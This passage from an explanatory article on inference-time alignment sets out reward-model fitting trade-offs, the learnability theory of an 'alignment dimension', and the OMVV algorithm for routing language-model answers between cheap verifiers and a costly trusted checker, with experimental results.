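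Fitting ratings can work better than fitting differences. If the base policy rarely writes both kinds of letter for the same prompt, the differences contain little information, but the ratings can still be compared across prompts. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, fitting ratings gave lower regret when prompts did not shift the rewards and informative pairs were rare. Fitting differences became better as the shifts grew.

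They also tested both approaches on responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 1,000 prompts, using three existing reward models in turn as the true reward. With at least 64 labelled responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 percent. Few developers could collect that many human ratings for each prompt.

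### When good responses are learnable

A developer may also have no reward model, only a class of possible reward functions. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies which classes allow a selection method to learn from labelled examples. In this setting, every response is either good or bad, the true reward function belongs to the class, and the base policy writes a good response with probability at least γ. The training data consist of m prompts with k sampled responses each, all correctly labelled. Given a new prompt and k sampled responses to it, the method must pick a good one.

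The answer depends on the class's *alignment dimension*, which is defined using pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The class shatters a set of pairs if, for every way of choosing one winner per pair, it contains a reward function that makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a method can learn to select good responses, with as small a failure rate as desired, if and only if this dimension is finite.

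In a simplified two-group example with only good and bad letters, the class contains two reward functions, one for each world. The class shatters a pair with one letter from each group, but shattering two pairs would require four reward functions, so the dimension is 1. One labelled letter from either group is enough to identify the real world.

The alignment dimension can be infinite if each prompt has its own law. Suppose there are infinitely many towns, each of which allows either withholding rent or deducting the cost of repairs, but not both. If any combination of local laws is possible, labels from 1,000 towns don't help predict the law in the next one. When a batch for a new town contains both kinds of letter, the method can only guess. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if a class shatters at least 4mk² pairs, there is a case in which the trained method has at least a 2/7 chance of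 having a failure rate of 1/8 or more. For 1,000 training prompts with ten responses each, that is 400,000 pairs. A class with infinite dimension shatters enough pairs for this result to apply to any amount of training data.

The problem becomes learnable if withholding rent is lawful in every town and deducting the cost is lawful only in some, again in any combination. A developer still cannot learn the full reward function, because no amount of data is enough to determine whether deducting the cost is lawful in a new town. But the method can return a letter about withholding rent whenever the batch contains one. If every letter is about deducting the cost, that remedy is almost certainly lawful, because a large batch will very probably contain a good response. The alignment dimension is 0, and the method needs no labels. A reward model that fits the training data perfectly, however, may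 still rate both remedies as lawful in every new town. Best-of-N would then have to break a tie and might return an unlawful letter.

For a class with finite dimension d, the general method learns to compare pairs of responses instead of scoring single ones. It compares every pair in the new batch and returns the response with the most wins. If it judges every pair of a good and a bad response correctly, each good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones. The method therefore returns a good response.

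To achieve a failure rate of η, the method needs about k = log(2/η)/γ responses per prompt and, ignoring constants and logarithms, about k²·d/η training prompts. For γ = 0.2, η = 0.05 and d = 10, that is 19 responses for each of about 72,000 prompts. The factor k² appears because one wrong comparison among the roughly k²/2 pairs of responses may spoil the result. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how few labels are enough, whether the same dimension is still decisive when each training prompt has a single labelled response, and how to extend the theory to graded rewards that a learner knows only through preferences.

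### Sending some answers to a trusted checker

A deployed system can sometimes learn an answer's true reward by asking an expert or running an exact test. In the two-group example, one check reveals which world is real, both for this prompt and for every later prompt under the same law. With 100 groups, finding the good one takes about 50 checks on average. Checks take money or time, so the system has to decide which answers to check.

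*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) studies a system with a cheap verifier and a trusted checker. It finds that the best policies use two thresholds on the cheap verifier's score. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the checker.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend this approach to several cheap verifiers, for a stream of questions whose subject and difficulty may change. Their algorithm, OMVV, handles each answer as follows:

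1. It picks one cheap verifier at random, favouring those that have agreed with the checker at low cost.
2. It combines the verifier's score with the share of other sampled answers to the same question that agree with this one.
3. It accepts the answer, rejects it or asks the checker, according to two thresholds kept for that verifier.
4. It also sends a random sample of accepted and rejected answers to the checker, and uses all the checker's verdicts to adjust the thresholds and the choice of verifier.

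Without the random audits, a system whose verifier confidently accepted wrong answers would never consult the checker, and its thresholds would never change. The adjustments are sized so that the error rate moves toward its target. For example, suppose the system may accept 20 percent of wrong answers, audits one accepted answer in ten and has a step size of 0.01. Each wrong acceptance that an audit finds raises the upper threshold by 0.01 × 0.8/0.1 = 0.08, an average of 0.008 for each wrong answer accepted. Each wrong answer that the system does not accept lowers the threshold by an average of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The two effects balance when the system accepts 20 percent of wrong answers.

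Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected exceed their targets by at most a margin that shrinks as each verifier handles more answers. This holds for any questions and any verifier accuracy. They also prove that over T answers, the combined cost and error of the chosen verifiers exceeds that of the best single verifier by at most order √T on average, so the excess per answer shrinks towards zero as T grows.

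As with a fixed verifier, the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on the base policy. If only 20 percent of answers are right and both error rates are 20 percent, half of the accepted answers are wrong. A designer with a weak base policy therefore needs a much lower false acceptance rate, which usually requires more checks.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and two small Qwen models were the verifiers. One verifier cost 0.1 per answer and the other 0.2, compared with 1 for the checker. Both error targets were 20 percent.

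| Questions | Answers checked | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost per answer | Problems solved | Problems solved with the better single verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 20% | 16% | 19% | 0.31 | 73% | 70% |
| Logic puzzles | 25% | 18% | 20% | 0.37 | 86% | 75% |
| TriviaQA | 17% | 20% | 20% | 0.28 | 83% | 81% |
| Algebra | 15% | 14% | 11% | 0.26 | 97% | 94% |

OMVV therefore cost roughly a quarter to a third as much as checking every answer. It met both targets on all four sets of questions, while systems with a single cheap verifier accepted between 26 and 84 percent of wrong answers. On MATH, it chose the cheaper verifier 55 percent of the time for easy problems and 19 percent for hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the gains to combining the choice among verifiers, the adaptation of their scores and the selective use of the checker, but the comparison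 does not separate these effects.

A program checked the answers to the logic puzzles and algebra problems by comparing them with the known solutions. GPT-4o checked the answers for MATH and TriviaQA. Its verdicts may be wrong, so the error rates for those two sets measure disagreement with GPT-4o.
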